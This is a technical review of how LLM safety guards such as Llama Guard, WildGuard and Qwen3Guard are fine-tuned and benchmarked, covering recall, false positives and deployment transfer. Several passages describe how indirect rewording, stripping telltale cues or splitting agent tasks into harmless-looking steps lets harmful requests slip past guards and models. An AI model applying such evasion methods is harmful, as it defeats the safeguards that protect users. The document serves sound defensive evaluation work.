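These figures count refusals, so they don't measure recall. A guard is meant to output a verdict such as "unsafe" rather than refuse, so a search for refusals can miss correct answers. Even before fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 "refused" only one prompt in 20 by this count, although it catches most plainly worded harmful prompts in other tests. Its refusal rate rose after fine-tuning, probably because it had begun to write like a chatbot.

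The sample is also very small. WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% is a change from seven prompts to one. If that one prompt was among the original seven, the guard lost six and gained none, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.03. If it was a different prompt, the guard lost seven and gained one, and the p-value is 0.07. Only Granite Guardian's fall, from 17 prompts to none, is too large to explain by chance in the choice of prompts.

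Granite Guardian stopped working, but the cause is less clear. Hossain and colleagues argue that guards store the distinction between harmful and benign in a few directions of their activations, which makes it easy to overwrite. The distance between the average harmful and average benign activations did fall from 12.19 to 0.00, but a numerical fault during training could also leave no difference between the two averages. Repeating the run with several seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

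The researchers also measured how often attacks succeeded against WildGuard, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. These percentages imply about 392 prompts, so successes rose from 36 to 67, which is better evidence than the keyword search. However, a successful attack here appears to mean that WildGuard produced harmful text, not that it labelled a harmful prompt benign.

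The choice of data also limits how widely the result applies. Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions, whereas an operator adapting a guard would normally train it on prompts labelled harmful or benign. The experiment is a good warning against fine-tuning a guard in the same way as a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about a guard trained on harmless prompts labelled "safe". Such a guard might simply become more lenient and recover most of its recall at a lower threshold.

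### Higher recall with more false positives

Fine-tuning can also raise recall while lowering precision. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 8B on 1,000 labelled prompts, half from WildGuard's training data and half from AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short analysis of each prompt, and the guard learned to produce such an analysis before its verdict. On WildGuardTest, recall rose from 66.3% to 86.3% and precision fell from 91.9% to 82.1%.

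They also trained a version on the labels alone, which shows how much the analysis contributed. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall and the number of prompts in each class.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Recall, adversarial prompts | False-positive rate, adversarial framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 66.3% | 91.9% | 5% | 51.3% | 7% |
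| Trained on labels | 85.3% | 86.8% | 10% | 84.5% | 17% |
| Trained on analyses and labels | 86.3% | 82.1% | 15% | 92.1% | 28% |

Labels alone provided almost all of the gain in overall recall. Adding the analyses raised recall by one more point and the false-positive rate by about five. Most of the new false positives were benign prompts framed like attacks, such as role-play or stories about hacking competitions. The full version flagged more than a quarter of these. (The paper's error analysis counts 34 false positives for the untouched guard, but its precision and recall imply 44.)

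Lin and colleagues argue that the analyses did more than lower the threshold. Compared with training on labels alone, the analyses raised recall and lowered precision on adversarial prompts but lowered recall and raised precision on ordinary ones, and a single shift in the threshold wouldn't do both. Training on labels alone, however, looks like a lower threshold, because it raised recall and lowered precision on both groups compared with the untouched guard.

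The training data would make such a shift more likely, because 773 of the 1,000 examples were harmful. If the guard's scores had been accurate probabilities for an even mix of harmful and harmless examples, training on this mix would multiply the odds of harm by 3.4, enough to raise a score of 0.23 to 0.50. Comparing the versions at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the gain remained.

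There was only one training run, and WildGuardTest comes from the same project as half of the training data. On JailbreakBench's 282 attack prompts, a separate source, detection rose from 89.7% to 100% with labels alone and to 98.2% with analyses. That test contains no benign prompts, so it can't show whether the guard got better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones or just became more likely to flag any prompt.

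### Guards that stop following their instructions

Fine-tuning can also weaken a guard's ability to follow a written policy. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained general Qwen3 models, rather than released guards, to give one-word verdicts on conversations using a classification rule stated in the prompt. Guards that read a policy work the same way.

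The training partly carried over to related tasks. A model trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks also became better at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents, improving 75% as much as it did with direct training on that task.

But the models also learned what to flag from the training examples instead of from the prompt. After training on cyberattacks, a model began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing". They call the other failure "sticking". When they asked a model whether the user was French in the same kind of conversation, it still answered yes to harmful requests, although it had answered the question correctly before training.

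Recall on a stress set can hide both problems. Overflowing makes a guard flag more kinds of harm, so its recall on a broad set rises, even if the operator's policy allows some of those prompts. Sticking has no effect on recall until someone changes the policy. A tester can check for both problems by running the same prompts under two policies that should give different verdicts and counting how many verdicts change.

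### Ways to limit the loss

One approach is to restrict how far training can move the guard from its original behaviour. Karne did this by distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. For each harmless training prompt, the loss was

−log p(safe) + w · Σₖ sₖ log(sₖ / tₖ),

where sₖ is the fine-tuned guard's probability for verdict k, tₖ is the untouched guard's, and w is a weight, set to 1. The added term is zero when the two guards agree and grows as they diverge. It applies only to harmless prompts, so the guard remains free to change its verdict on harmful ones.

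Distillation helped Qwen3Guard only slightly. Adding harmless prompts that contain harm words to the training data had already reduced its false-positive rate on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%, and distillation reduced it to 4.8%. That second reduction amounts to about five of the 250 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Llama Guard 3, the two changes together more than halved the false-positive rate, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

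Hossain and colleagues restricted the activations instead. They identified 32 directions per layer intended to capture the difference between 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts, and added a penalty whenever training moved the activations along them. The penalty grew when it conflicted with the new task. With the penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75% instead of 0%, and WildGuard's was 20% instead of 5%. WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below its original 9.2%. The refusal rates have the weaknesses already described, and the prompts used to find the directions covered few kinds of harm. The method looks promising for preventing a total collapse, but it still needs to be tested by counting the guards' verdicts.

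Adding general instruction data helps guards that must follow a changing policy, but the order of training matters. A classification example contributes one token to the training loss, while an answer in Martin and Roger's instruction data averaged 4,000. Their mix had 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million instruction tokens, so shuffling them together largely drowned out the classification training. Training on classification first and instructions afterwards kept the benefits of the classification training. In their tests, instruction training largely corrected both overflowing and sticking, with a slight loss on the original task. They replaced the instruction dataset's answers with ones from the model being trained, so that it wouldn't also have to learn a new writing style.

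This contrasts with the damage from Alpaca, which is also instruction data, possibly because Martin and Roger started with general models that already followed instructions, while a guard that has only produced verdicts has to learn a new kind of output. Instruction data is therefore not necessarily safe for every guard.

Developers can also mix old examples with the new ones, so that training still rewards what the guard already does well. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on harmless data and reduced harmful outputs by up to 41% by adding safety examples equal to 0.05% of the training data. They selected these examples for the behaviour each one showed and for variety across kinds of harm. The equivalent for a guard would be a small, varied sample of its earlier labelled prompts, but this result doesn't show how much recall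 that would preserve.

Further training does not always cause forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated one guard on ten types of attack in sequence and reports a 100% defence success rate on all ten when training used all the available examples. A guard that flags too much could also reach this rate, so operators should recheck the false-positive rate after every such update.

Including both harmful and harmless prompts in each style is the remedy with the best evidence, because Karne tested it on two guards and reset the thresholds each time. It is also the only one of these remedies that addresses the proposed cause. An operator adding harmful prompts in a new style, such as role-play, would also collect or write harmless prompts in that style, using the same writers or the same model for both. The OR-Bench results show that it is just as important to match hard benign prompts with harmful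 ones in the same style. Karne's harmful rewrites reduced the damage from OR-Bench but didn't prevent it, perhaps because they lacked the persuasion and jailbreak styles on which recall fell most.

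## What a harmful-only benchmark can and cannot show

Stress sets made only of harmful prompts measure recall. The most useful comparisons so far have paired that recall with a false-positive rate measured on other prompts, but many published results omit the false-positive rate. An operator who knows only that a guard catches 90% of HarmBench prompts can't work out how many harmless requests it would block, or what share of its flags would be correct.

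### The precision formula

Suppose a guard receives N requests, a share π of which are harmful. With recall R, it flags πRN harmful requests. With false-positive rate F, it flags (1 − π)FN benign ones. Precision is the harmful share of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A harmful-only set can provide an estimate of R in this formula, but not of F or π. It has no benign prompts from which to measure F, and whoever built it chose how many harmful prompts to include, so it carries no information about π. Adding more harmful prompts reduces only the uncertainty in R. Statisticians would call precision "not identified" here, because even unlimited data of this kind would be consistent with very different values of it. For example, if R is exactly 90% and π is 1%, precision could be anywhere from 0.9% (if F is 100%) to 100% (if F is zero).

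The table shows three guards with 90% recall, each receiving 100,000 requests of which 1,000 are harmful.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 95.0% |

All three would get the same score on a harmful-only benchmark. A guard that flagged every request would score higher, at 100%, although its precision and accuracy on this traffic would both be 1%.

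At this prevalence, precision depends much more on F than on R. If the second guard's recall rose from 90% to 100%, its precision would rise only from 48% to 50%. Halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 65%. The share of live requests that the guard flags would help, but it gives only one equation with two unknowns, π and F.

Recall is hard to interpret without F. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that the unmodified Qwen3Guard caught almost none of 105 indirectly worded harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat's benign prompts, but caught 68% of the requests at a threshold that flagged 10% of the benign prompts.

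### F1 as recall rewritten

Precision is always 100% on an all-harmful set, so F1 is 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. A recall of 0.90 gives an F1 of 0.947. The inverse formula is R = F1 / (2 − F1).

On a harmful-only benchmark, reporting F1 instead of recall makes misses look smaller. The gap between F1 and a perfect score is (1 − R) / (1 + R), where R is recall. This is about half the miss rate when recall is high, so a guard that misses 2% of the prompts has an F1 of about 99%. Precision is 1.0 for any guard that flags at least one prompt, because there are no harmless prompts to flag by mistake. Harsh and colleagues list a precision of 1.0 on HarmBench for all 14 guards they compared, including MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech classifier that caught only 2% of those prompts.

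Testers should also check which F1 their software calculates. Zaratiana and colleagues describe their scores as macro-averaged F1, which often means the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts. On an all-harmful set, a guard that missed even one prompt would then score below 50%, because its F1 for benign prompts would be zero. GLiGuard's 99.0 on HarmBench must therefore be the F1 for harmful prompts alone.

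### Leaderboards and published averages

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) compares 13 models on 40 datasets. Of the 28 sets of English prompts, 19 contain only unsafe prompts. The paper reports recall on those 19 and F1 on the other nine, and warns that a harmful-only set can reveal a guard's weaknesses but can't establish its general strengths.

Their results support the warning. They tested two guards that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama Guard, one with a strict policy ("Defensive") and one with a permissive policy ("Permissive"). The Defensive version had higher recall on all 19 harmful-only sets. The Permissive version had higher F1 on seven of the nine sets with both harmful and safe examples, including ToxicChat, where it scored 0.678 and the Defensive version scored 0.577. The Defensive version probably just flags more of everything, which a test using only harmful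 prompts would not reveal.

The public GuardBench leaderboard no longer separates the two kinds of set. It merges prompts from many sources into one English pool and averages six F1 scores: one for the pool, four for its translations, and one for a set of conversations. The translated pools are 61% unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 76% on each. It would have an F1 of 68% on the conversation set, which appears to be about 52% unsafe. Its average would be about 74%, higher than the averages of four of the 15 guards listed, including two versions of Google's ShieldGemma.

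People also quote these averages without defining them. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of "86% and 85%" for its top four guards across GuardBench's 40 datasets. A reader could easily mistake these for the share of correct verdicts, but the leaderboard's figures are F1 scores averaged over six pools.

Other evaluators penalise over-flagging more heavily. HiveTrace's leaderboard reports recall for all-harmful sets and the false-positive rate for all-benign ones. Where it has both, it takes the harmonic mean of recall and the share of benign prompts passed, so a guard that passes no benign prompts scores zero. It then averages sets into groups, and groups into a final score, giving poor results more weight. HiveTrace publishes no confidence intervals and admits that small differences in rank may mean nothing.

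Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, uses only test sets that contain both harmful and benign prompts. It averages F1 over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and separately plots recall against the share of benign prompts passed.

The score of a guard that flags every prompt is a quick test of any of these methods.

| Measure | Score of a guard that flags everything |
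|---|---|
| Recall or F1 on a harmful-only set | 100% |
| GuardBench leaderboard, average F1 | about 74% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% |
| Artificial Analysis, average F1 | about 45% |
| HiveTrace, score for a set with both classes | 0% |

Papers that introduce new guards often average F1 across test sets that contain only one class of prompt and sets that contain both. Zaratiana and colleagues use five prompt sets, two of which (SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench) are entirely harmful. Leaving those two sets out changes how the guards rank by average F1.

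| Guard | Average F1, all five sets | Average F1, three sets with both classes |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 89.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 88.0 | 80.6 |
| GLiGuard | 87.7 | 80.6 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.5 | 72.4 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 69.6 | 68.8 |

Leaving out the two harmful-only sets moves NemoGuard from fifth to first, though only narrowly. NemoGuard is weak on those sets, and its F1 of 75.2 on HarmBench means it caught only about 60% of the prompts. But false positives cannot lower the scores on those two sets, which make up two-fifths of the five-set average. In the seven-set comparison in *HaloGuard 1.0*, leaving out the same two sets moves NemoGuard from sixth to second among the eight baselines. HaloGuard's own models stay ahead of the baselines, and the smaller one's lead over the best of them grows from 3.9 points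 to 5.5.

The averaging can also influence how developers configure a guard. Zaratiana and colleagues tested a rule that marks a prompt unsafe whenever GLiGuard assigns it a harm category, even if the main safety label is "safe". This rule can only add flags, so it can't lower the score on a harmful-only set. It raised the five-set average from 87.0 to 87.7, and they made it the default. However, the average on the three sets with both classes fell from 82.0 to 80.6. The rule raised recall by about eight points on SimpleSafetyTests and six on HarmBench, but whether that is worth the extra false positives depends on the traffic and can't be determined from the five-set average.

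The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* chooses the better of two modes for each benchmark before averaging. The strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, so it can never do worse than the loose mode on an all-harmful set. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the report uses strict scores on five sets and loose scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, which gives an average of 90.0. The strict mode alone averages 86.2. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing which kind of prompt will arrive, so they couldn't get the 90.0 average in practice.

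### Why adding benign prompts is not enough

Adding a benign-only set makes F measurable, but precision over the combined pool still depends on how many harmful and benign prompts the pool's author included.

F1 also changes with the share of harmful prompts, even if the guard's behaviour stays the same. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 93% on a pool that is 61% harmful, as the GuardBench pools are. Its F1 would be 70% at ToxicChat's 7% and 26% at 1%.

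The evaluation split of WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, almost the reverse of real traffic. *CT0* (2026), which describes a transformer model for cybersecurity, reports that its fast screening stage catches 88.9% of the harmful prompts and flags 6.7% of the benign ones. Precision on that mix is 99%. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of 12%. That estimate is rough because the 6.7% is only 14 of 210 benign prompts. The 95% interval for that rate is about 4% to 11%, which puts precision between 8% and 18%.

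An operator can replace the benchmark's mix with a better estimate of π, as this calculation does. Correcting F is harder because it depends on which benign prompts the guard receives. WildJailbreak's benign prompts are deliberately worded like attacks, so the guard would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 5%, 7% and 24% for Llama Guard 4 on three test sets.

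The range can be even wider. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-8B flagged none of their 300 clearly benign prompts. The precision and recall that Harsh and colleagues report imply that the 4-billion-parameter version flagged 46% of their benign items. Both tests counted the label "controversial" as harmful. At 90% recall and 1% prevalence, a false-positive rate of 46% would give a precision of under 2%, and a rate of zero would give 100%.

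Harsh and colleagues took all their benign items from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text rather than requests to an assistant. An automated tool, Perspective API, scored each item's toxicity, and they labelled items scoring 0.5 or lower as safe. About 79% of these "safe" items scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so most were borderline. Each score was also an average over the prompt and the text that followed it, although the comparison tested guards on the prompts alone. Bassani and Sanchez excluded RealToxicityPrompts from GuardBench because its labels came from an automated tool.

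If the harmful and benign prompts come from different datasets, a guard may also separate them by source, the shortcut that Fomin described.

### Recall first, or both errors together

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should be the primary measure because a missed harmful prompt poses a greater risk than a false alarm, and they rank all 14 guards by it. They also show that precision alone can be misleading. ShieldGemma had the highest precision in their comparison, 82%, but missed 55% of the unsafe items. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a policy supplied by the operator, had a precision of 81% but missed 75%.

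This position is strongest when harm is severe and a false alarm has minor consequences, for instance if a flag only sends the prompt to a second check. Artificial Analysis takes a similar view of clinical tools and child safety, where it says a single miss can be unacceptable. For consumer chat and creative tools, it gives more weight to letting harmless requests through.

When guards are ranked by recall alone, a guard can rise simply by flagging more prompts. Qwen3Guard-4B ranked first in recall, at 84%, but seventh in balanced accuracy. (Harsh and colleagues label this column ROC-AUC, but the values match balanced accuracy, which suggests that they calculated it from verdicts instead of scores.) Its first place also depended on counting the "controversial" label as unsafe, which raised its false-positive rate from about 7% to 46%. If the label had been counted as safe, the model would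 have ranked tenth.

The claim that misses cost more also needs a number. Suppose one guard has higher recall than another by ΔR and a higher false-positive rate by ΔF. The first is worth choosing if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − π)ΔF / (πΔR).

Qwen3Guard caught 6.7 percentage points more of the unsafe items than Nemotron Safety, the second-place guard, but it also flagged 14.9 points more of the safe ones. In the benchmark, 54.7% of items are unsafe, so Qwen3Guard is the better choice there if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of items were unsafe, a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad. Some harms are that serious, but the general principle that misses are worse than false alarms doesn't justify such a high ratio. These false-positive rates come from borderline items, so the ratio for ordinary traffic could be very different.

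Other papers want missed harmful prompts and blocked benign prompts reported together. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that a guard that catches harmful prompts but blocks too many benign ones may be too restrictive to use, and that one that minimises false positives but misses harmful requests isn't an effective safety layer. *CircleGuardBench*, another guard benchmark, likewise warns that testing only on obviously harmful prompts gives a partial picture.

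Combining both errors in one score again requires deciding how much each one matters. Under HiveTrace's formula for a single set, a guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate scores 92.4%, while one with 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 91.5%. In 100,000 requests with 1,000 harmful ones, the higher-scoring guard would catch 50 more harmful requests but block 3,960 more benign ones. A child-safety service might accept that tradeoff, but the operator of a general chatbot probably wouldn't.

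The two positions can be reconciled. An operator can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, adjust each guard to that rate, and then rank the guards by recall. Misses still determine the ranking, but a guard can no longer rank first by flagging everything.

### Where harmful-only sets work well

Harmful-only sets work well for checking whether a new version of a guard has lost recall, as long as the tester matches the versions' false-positive rates on a separate benign pool. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the version trained on both harmful and benign rewrites caught 47% of the 105 indirect requests at the threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, and 98% at the threshold that flagged 10%. It beat the original guard at all six thresholds tested, so looser flagging on WildChat can't explain its advantage on those requests.

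Harmful-only benchmarks can also reveal which kinds of harmful prompts a classifier tends to miss. In Bassani and Sanchez's results, the original Llama Guard caught 86% of SimpleSafetyTests but only 13% of MITRE, a set of 977 cybersecurity prompts. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of MITRE. An operator worried about cyberattacks could rule out the original Llama Guard based on its MITRE result, without testing any benign prompts.

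Testers should report recall on each harmful-only set separately, because a pooled figure can hide a failure on one set. In Harsh and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3Guard-4B had the highest overall recall but ranked 11th on StrongREJECT, where it caught 84 of 154 prompts and five other guards caught all 154. StrongREJECT supplies under 0.4% of the unsafe items, so this failure barely affects overall recall. The cause could be a weakness in the model or an error in how the testers read its answers, and either would be worth finding before deployment.

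A harmful-only benchmark also saves labeling work. If 1% of requests are harmful, a tester would have to label about 30,000 random requests to find 300 harmful ones. A ready-made stress set provides 300 harmful requests immediately, though they may differ from those the operator's own users send.

A miss is evidence of a guard's failure only if the prompt is harmful under the guard's policy. Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors on English benchmarks and judged that 77% of the missed "harmful" prompts were harmless and 3% of the apparent false positives were harmful. One of the mislabelled prompts asked for a joke about men, and on a benchmark where every prompt is labelled "harmful", flagging that prompt would raise a guard's score. The 77% may be too high, because the company was judging its own product by its own policy.

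## Whether stress-set recall carries over to the harmful requests a deployment receives

A harmful-only set measures a guard's recall on that set's prompts. Real users may word the same requests differently, and the guard may catch a different share of them. Public stress sets differ so much that they can't all resemble real traffic. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that HarmBench prompts average 18 tokens and WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts average 142. At a 1% false-positive rate, WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of the harmful prompts from every source tested in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). It caught only 54% of the indirectly worded requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, where the 1% false-positive rate was measured on a different pool of benign prompts.

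### Reweighting recall by type of request

An operator who knows which types of harmful request users send can adjust a stress-set result to match:

deployment recall = Σₜ qₜRₜ

Here qₜ is the share of the deployment's harmful requests of type t, and Rₜ is the guard's recall on stress-set prompts of that type. The types can be wordings, languages, harm categories or combinations of these, and the shares must add up to 1.

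Any average over a stress set already uses this formula, with shares that come from how the set was built. *RealGuard* (2026), for instance, weights each benchmark's F1 by its number of samples, regardless of how common such prompts are in use. Near-duplicates also give some requests extra weight. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set.

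The formula assumes that within each type, the guard catches the same share of real requests as of stress-set prompts. This assumption can fail even for narrowly defined types. According to the per-source results in Karne's paper, WildGuard caught 65% of the indirect requests derived from HarmBench but only 33% of those derived from Aegis 2.0. Splitting the types further would help, but each type would then contain fewer prompts, and its share of real traffic would be harder to estimate.

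The formula also works only if the tester has measured every type of harmful request that the deployment receives. *AgentHazard* (2026) covers a type that single-prompt sets omit, in which a harmful task for a computer-using agent is split into steps that each look harmless. Given all the steps together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% of the tasks and the Qwen3Guard models flagged 15% to 17%. No guard flagged more than 5% from the first step alone. New types can also appear after deployment. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production guard at the security company Sangfor, where customers report kinds of harm that the guard was never trained on. In the paper's example, a bank finds that requests for help with gambling are getting through.

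### How much wording changes recall

Karne's experiment shows how large the adjustment can be. The table shows recall for four guards, used without further training, on the same 647 requests in all three wordings. Each guard was set to flag 1% of benign WildChat prompts.

The last two columns apply the formula to two mixes of wording. The benchmark mix matches the 647 original prompts, of which 335 were blunt, 298 direct and 14 indirect. The other mix is invented, with 60% indirect, 30% direct and 10% blunt requests.

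| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Benchmark mix | Invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 84% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 93% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 75% | 65% |

For Llama Guard 3, the invented mix gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 77 + 0.1 × 94, or about 42%. A tester who used only blunt prompts would have reported 94%. The order of the guards changes too. Llama Guard 3 is ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard on the benchmark mix but 23 points behind it on the invented one. (The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less stable than the others, because its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests changed between runs. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.)

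An operator who doesn't know the shares of these three wordings can still calculate limits on recall. Depending on the mix, Llama Guard 3's recall could be anywhere from 15% to 94%, and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 59% to 76%. If at least half of the harmful requests were indirect, Llama Guard 3's recall would be at most about 55%.

A type of request that makes up a large share of the traffic needs many prompts in the stress set. If the tester had used only the original requests, the estimate for indirect wording would have come from 14 prompts. At a weight of 60% and a recall of 15%, sampling error from those 14 prompts alone would give the overall estimate a margin of about 11 percentage points either way.

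Recall at a matched false-positive rate also depends on the benign traffic, because that traffic determines the threshold. The thresholds set on WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. An operator with traffic like that would need stricter thresholds to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, which would lower recall. The effect is much larger with hard benign prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ShieldGemma's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 80% to 95% when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest.

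### Recall on requests the protected model would answer

A guard's misses matter most when the main model then gives a harmful answer. To find these cases, Karne sent each version of each request to Gemma 4 31B eight times. A judge model labelled every reply, and a version counted as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

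The guards did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. The table shows recall on the indirect versions. The last three rows are for monitors that read Gemma's activations. One of these monitors, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
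| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 (4.0–12.9) |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 (1.7–2.6) |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 (1.2–1.6) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 (1.0–1.3) |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 (2.6–4.0) |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 (2.7–3.9) |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 (2.3–3.5) |

The more likely explanation is that the guards and Gemma both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. It is less likely that Gemma answers the milder requests and the guards sensibly let those through. Recall, pooled over the four text guards, was higher on refused than on answered requests in all eight harm categories. Karne also examined 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer version. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 86% of the requests both rated at least one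 answer harmful. Severity could still differ somewhat within each category.

Combining these results with the invented mix shows what each guard would add to the model's own refusals. Without a guard, Gemma would answer about 35% of the harmful requests at least once in eight attempts. Llama Guard 3 would reduce that only to 32%, even though its recall on the mix is 42%, because Gemma would already refuse most of the requests the guard catches. The figure would be 24% with Qwen3Guard, 18% with WildGuard and 16% with gpt-oss-safeguard, although WildGuard has higher recall than gpt-oss-safeguard.

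### Whether to score guards only on answered requests

Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse adds nothing, so recall on the requests the model answers should be reported alongside the usual figures. This makes sense if the filter's only job is to prevent harmful answers. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) goes further and scores the filter and the model together. Its main safety measure, "harmful exposure", is the number of harmful responses shown to users divided by the number of incoming messages. A filter can improve this figure only by stopping harmful responses that users would otherwise have seen.

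The main objection is that the score then depends on both the guard and the model, so it can change when the operator replaces the model. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The guards' verdicts were the same, but the ratio for Llama Guard 3 fell from 6.4 to 3.4. This implies that its recall on answered requests was about 9% instead of 4%.

Other models differ even more in which requests they answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of them. Of those 509, 159 drew a harmful response from just one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. The study collected one reply to each prompt from each model, which probably exaggerates the differences, since a model that refused once might have answered on another attempt.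 Still, a guard tested on the prompts that one of these models answers would face a very different set when paired with another.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has answered. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on reworded requests and counted a reply as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of all the harmful prompts but only 19% of those counted as answered. This looks like Karne's result, but an audit of 135 of these "answers" found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in words that weren't on the list. Karne's labels are more reliable because a model judged each whole reply, though two human annotators agreed with that judge only moderately (kappa of about 0.6), mainly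 because they counted more replies as harmful help than it did.

Besides blocking answers, a guard may log harmful prompts so that staff can investigate or suspend accounts. In that case, a request that the model refused is still worth catching, because the user may rephrase it until the model complies or take it to another service. Recall for this purpose should be measured on all harmful requests, since leaving out the refused ones would discard useful evidence.

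An operator could check the model's answers instead, and would then not need to predict what the model will do. Classifying answers appears to be harder than classifying prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for responses, reports that the 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard models have an F1 of 95.9 on WildGuardTest's prompts and 71.9 on its responses.

It seems best for an operator choosing a prompt guard to report recall on all harmful requests and, separately, on those that the deployed model answers. The operator should measure the second figure using the model as deployed, including its system prompt, which Karne's test left out, and recalculate it whenever the model changes. The figure is useful only if there are enough answered requests. Only 12 of the blunt requests were answered, so the ratio for Llama Guard 3 on these could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3.

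### Whether stress sets err high or low

A stress set could underestimate recall because its prompts are harder than ordinary harmful requests. Many people who ask for something harmful may ask directly, without the role-play and disguises found in WildJailbreak. A guard that catches 60% of elaborate jailbreaks might catch nearly all direct requests.

A stress set could also overestimate recall on deployment traffic because its prompts are unusually blunt. Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, make this argument about AdvBench and HarmBench. They found that both sets rely heavily on phrases such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught", which they believe real attackers rarely use. When they had a language model remove such cues from the HarmBench prompts while keeping the aim, the average rate of unsafe and usable answers across ten models rose from 11%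 to 79%.

This shows that the models' refusals depend on the cues, but the claim about attackers is based on judgement. Golchin and Wetter examined word counts in the benchmarks, not logs of real harmful requests. Few of Karne's original prompts were indirect, which supports the view that benchmarks are blunt. Young found that recall dropped on newly written prompts, which shows that such bluntness can make a guard look better. Neither result shows how real users phrase harmful requests.

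The closest available comparison between stress-set recall and recall on real requests uses ToxicChat, whose real user prompts date from 30 March to 12 April 2023, according to *Granite Guardian* (2024). In Alderete and colleagues' tests, the prompted Ministral caught 94.7% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and about 60% of WildJailbreak's harmful ones. It caught about two-thirds of ToxicChat's harmful prompts, a figure inferred from its balanced accuracy and false-positive rate. If ToxicChat is a fair sample of real harmful requests, this model's recall on OR-Bench is much higher than its recall on real harmful requests, and its recall on WildJailbreak is slightly lower.

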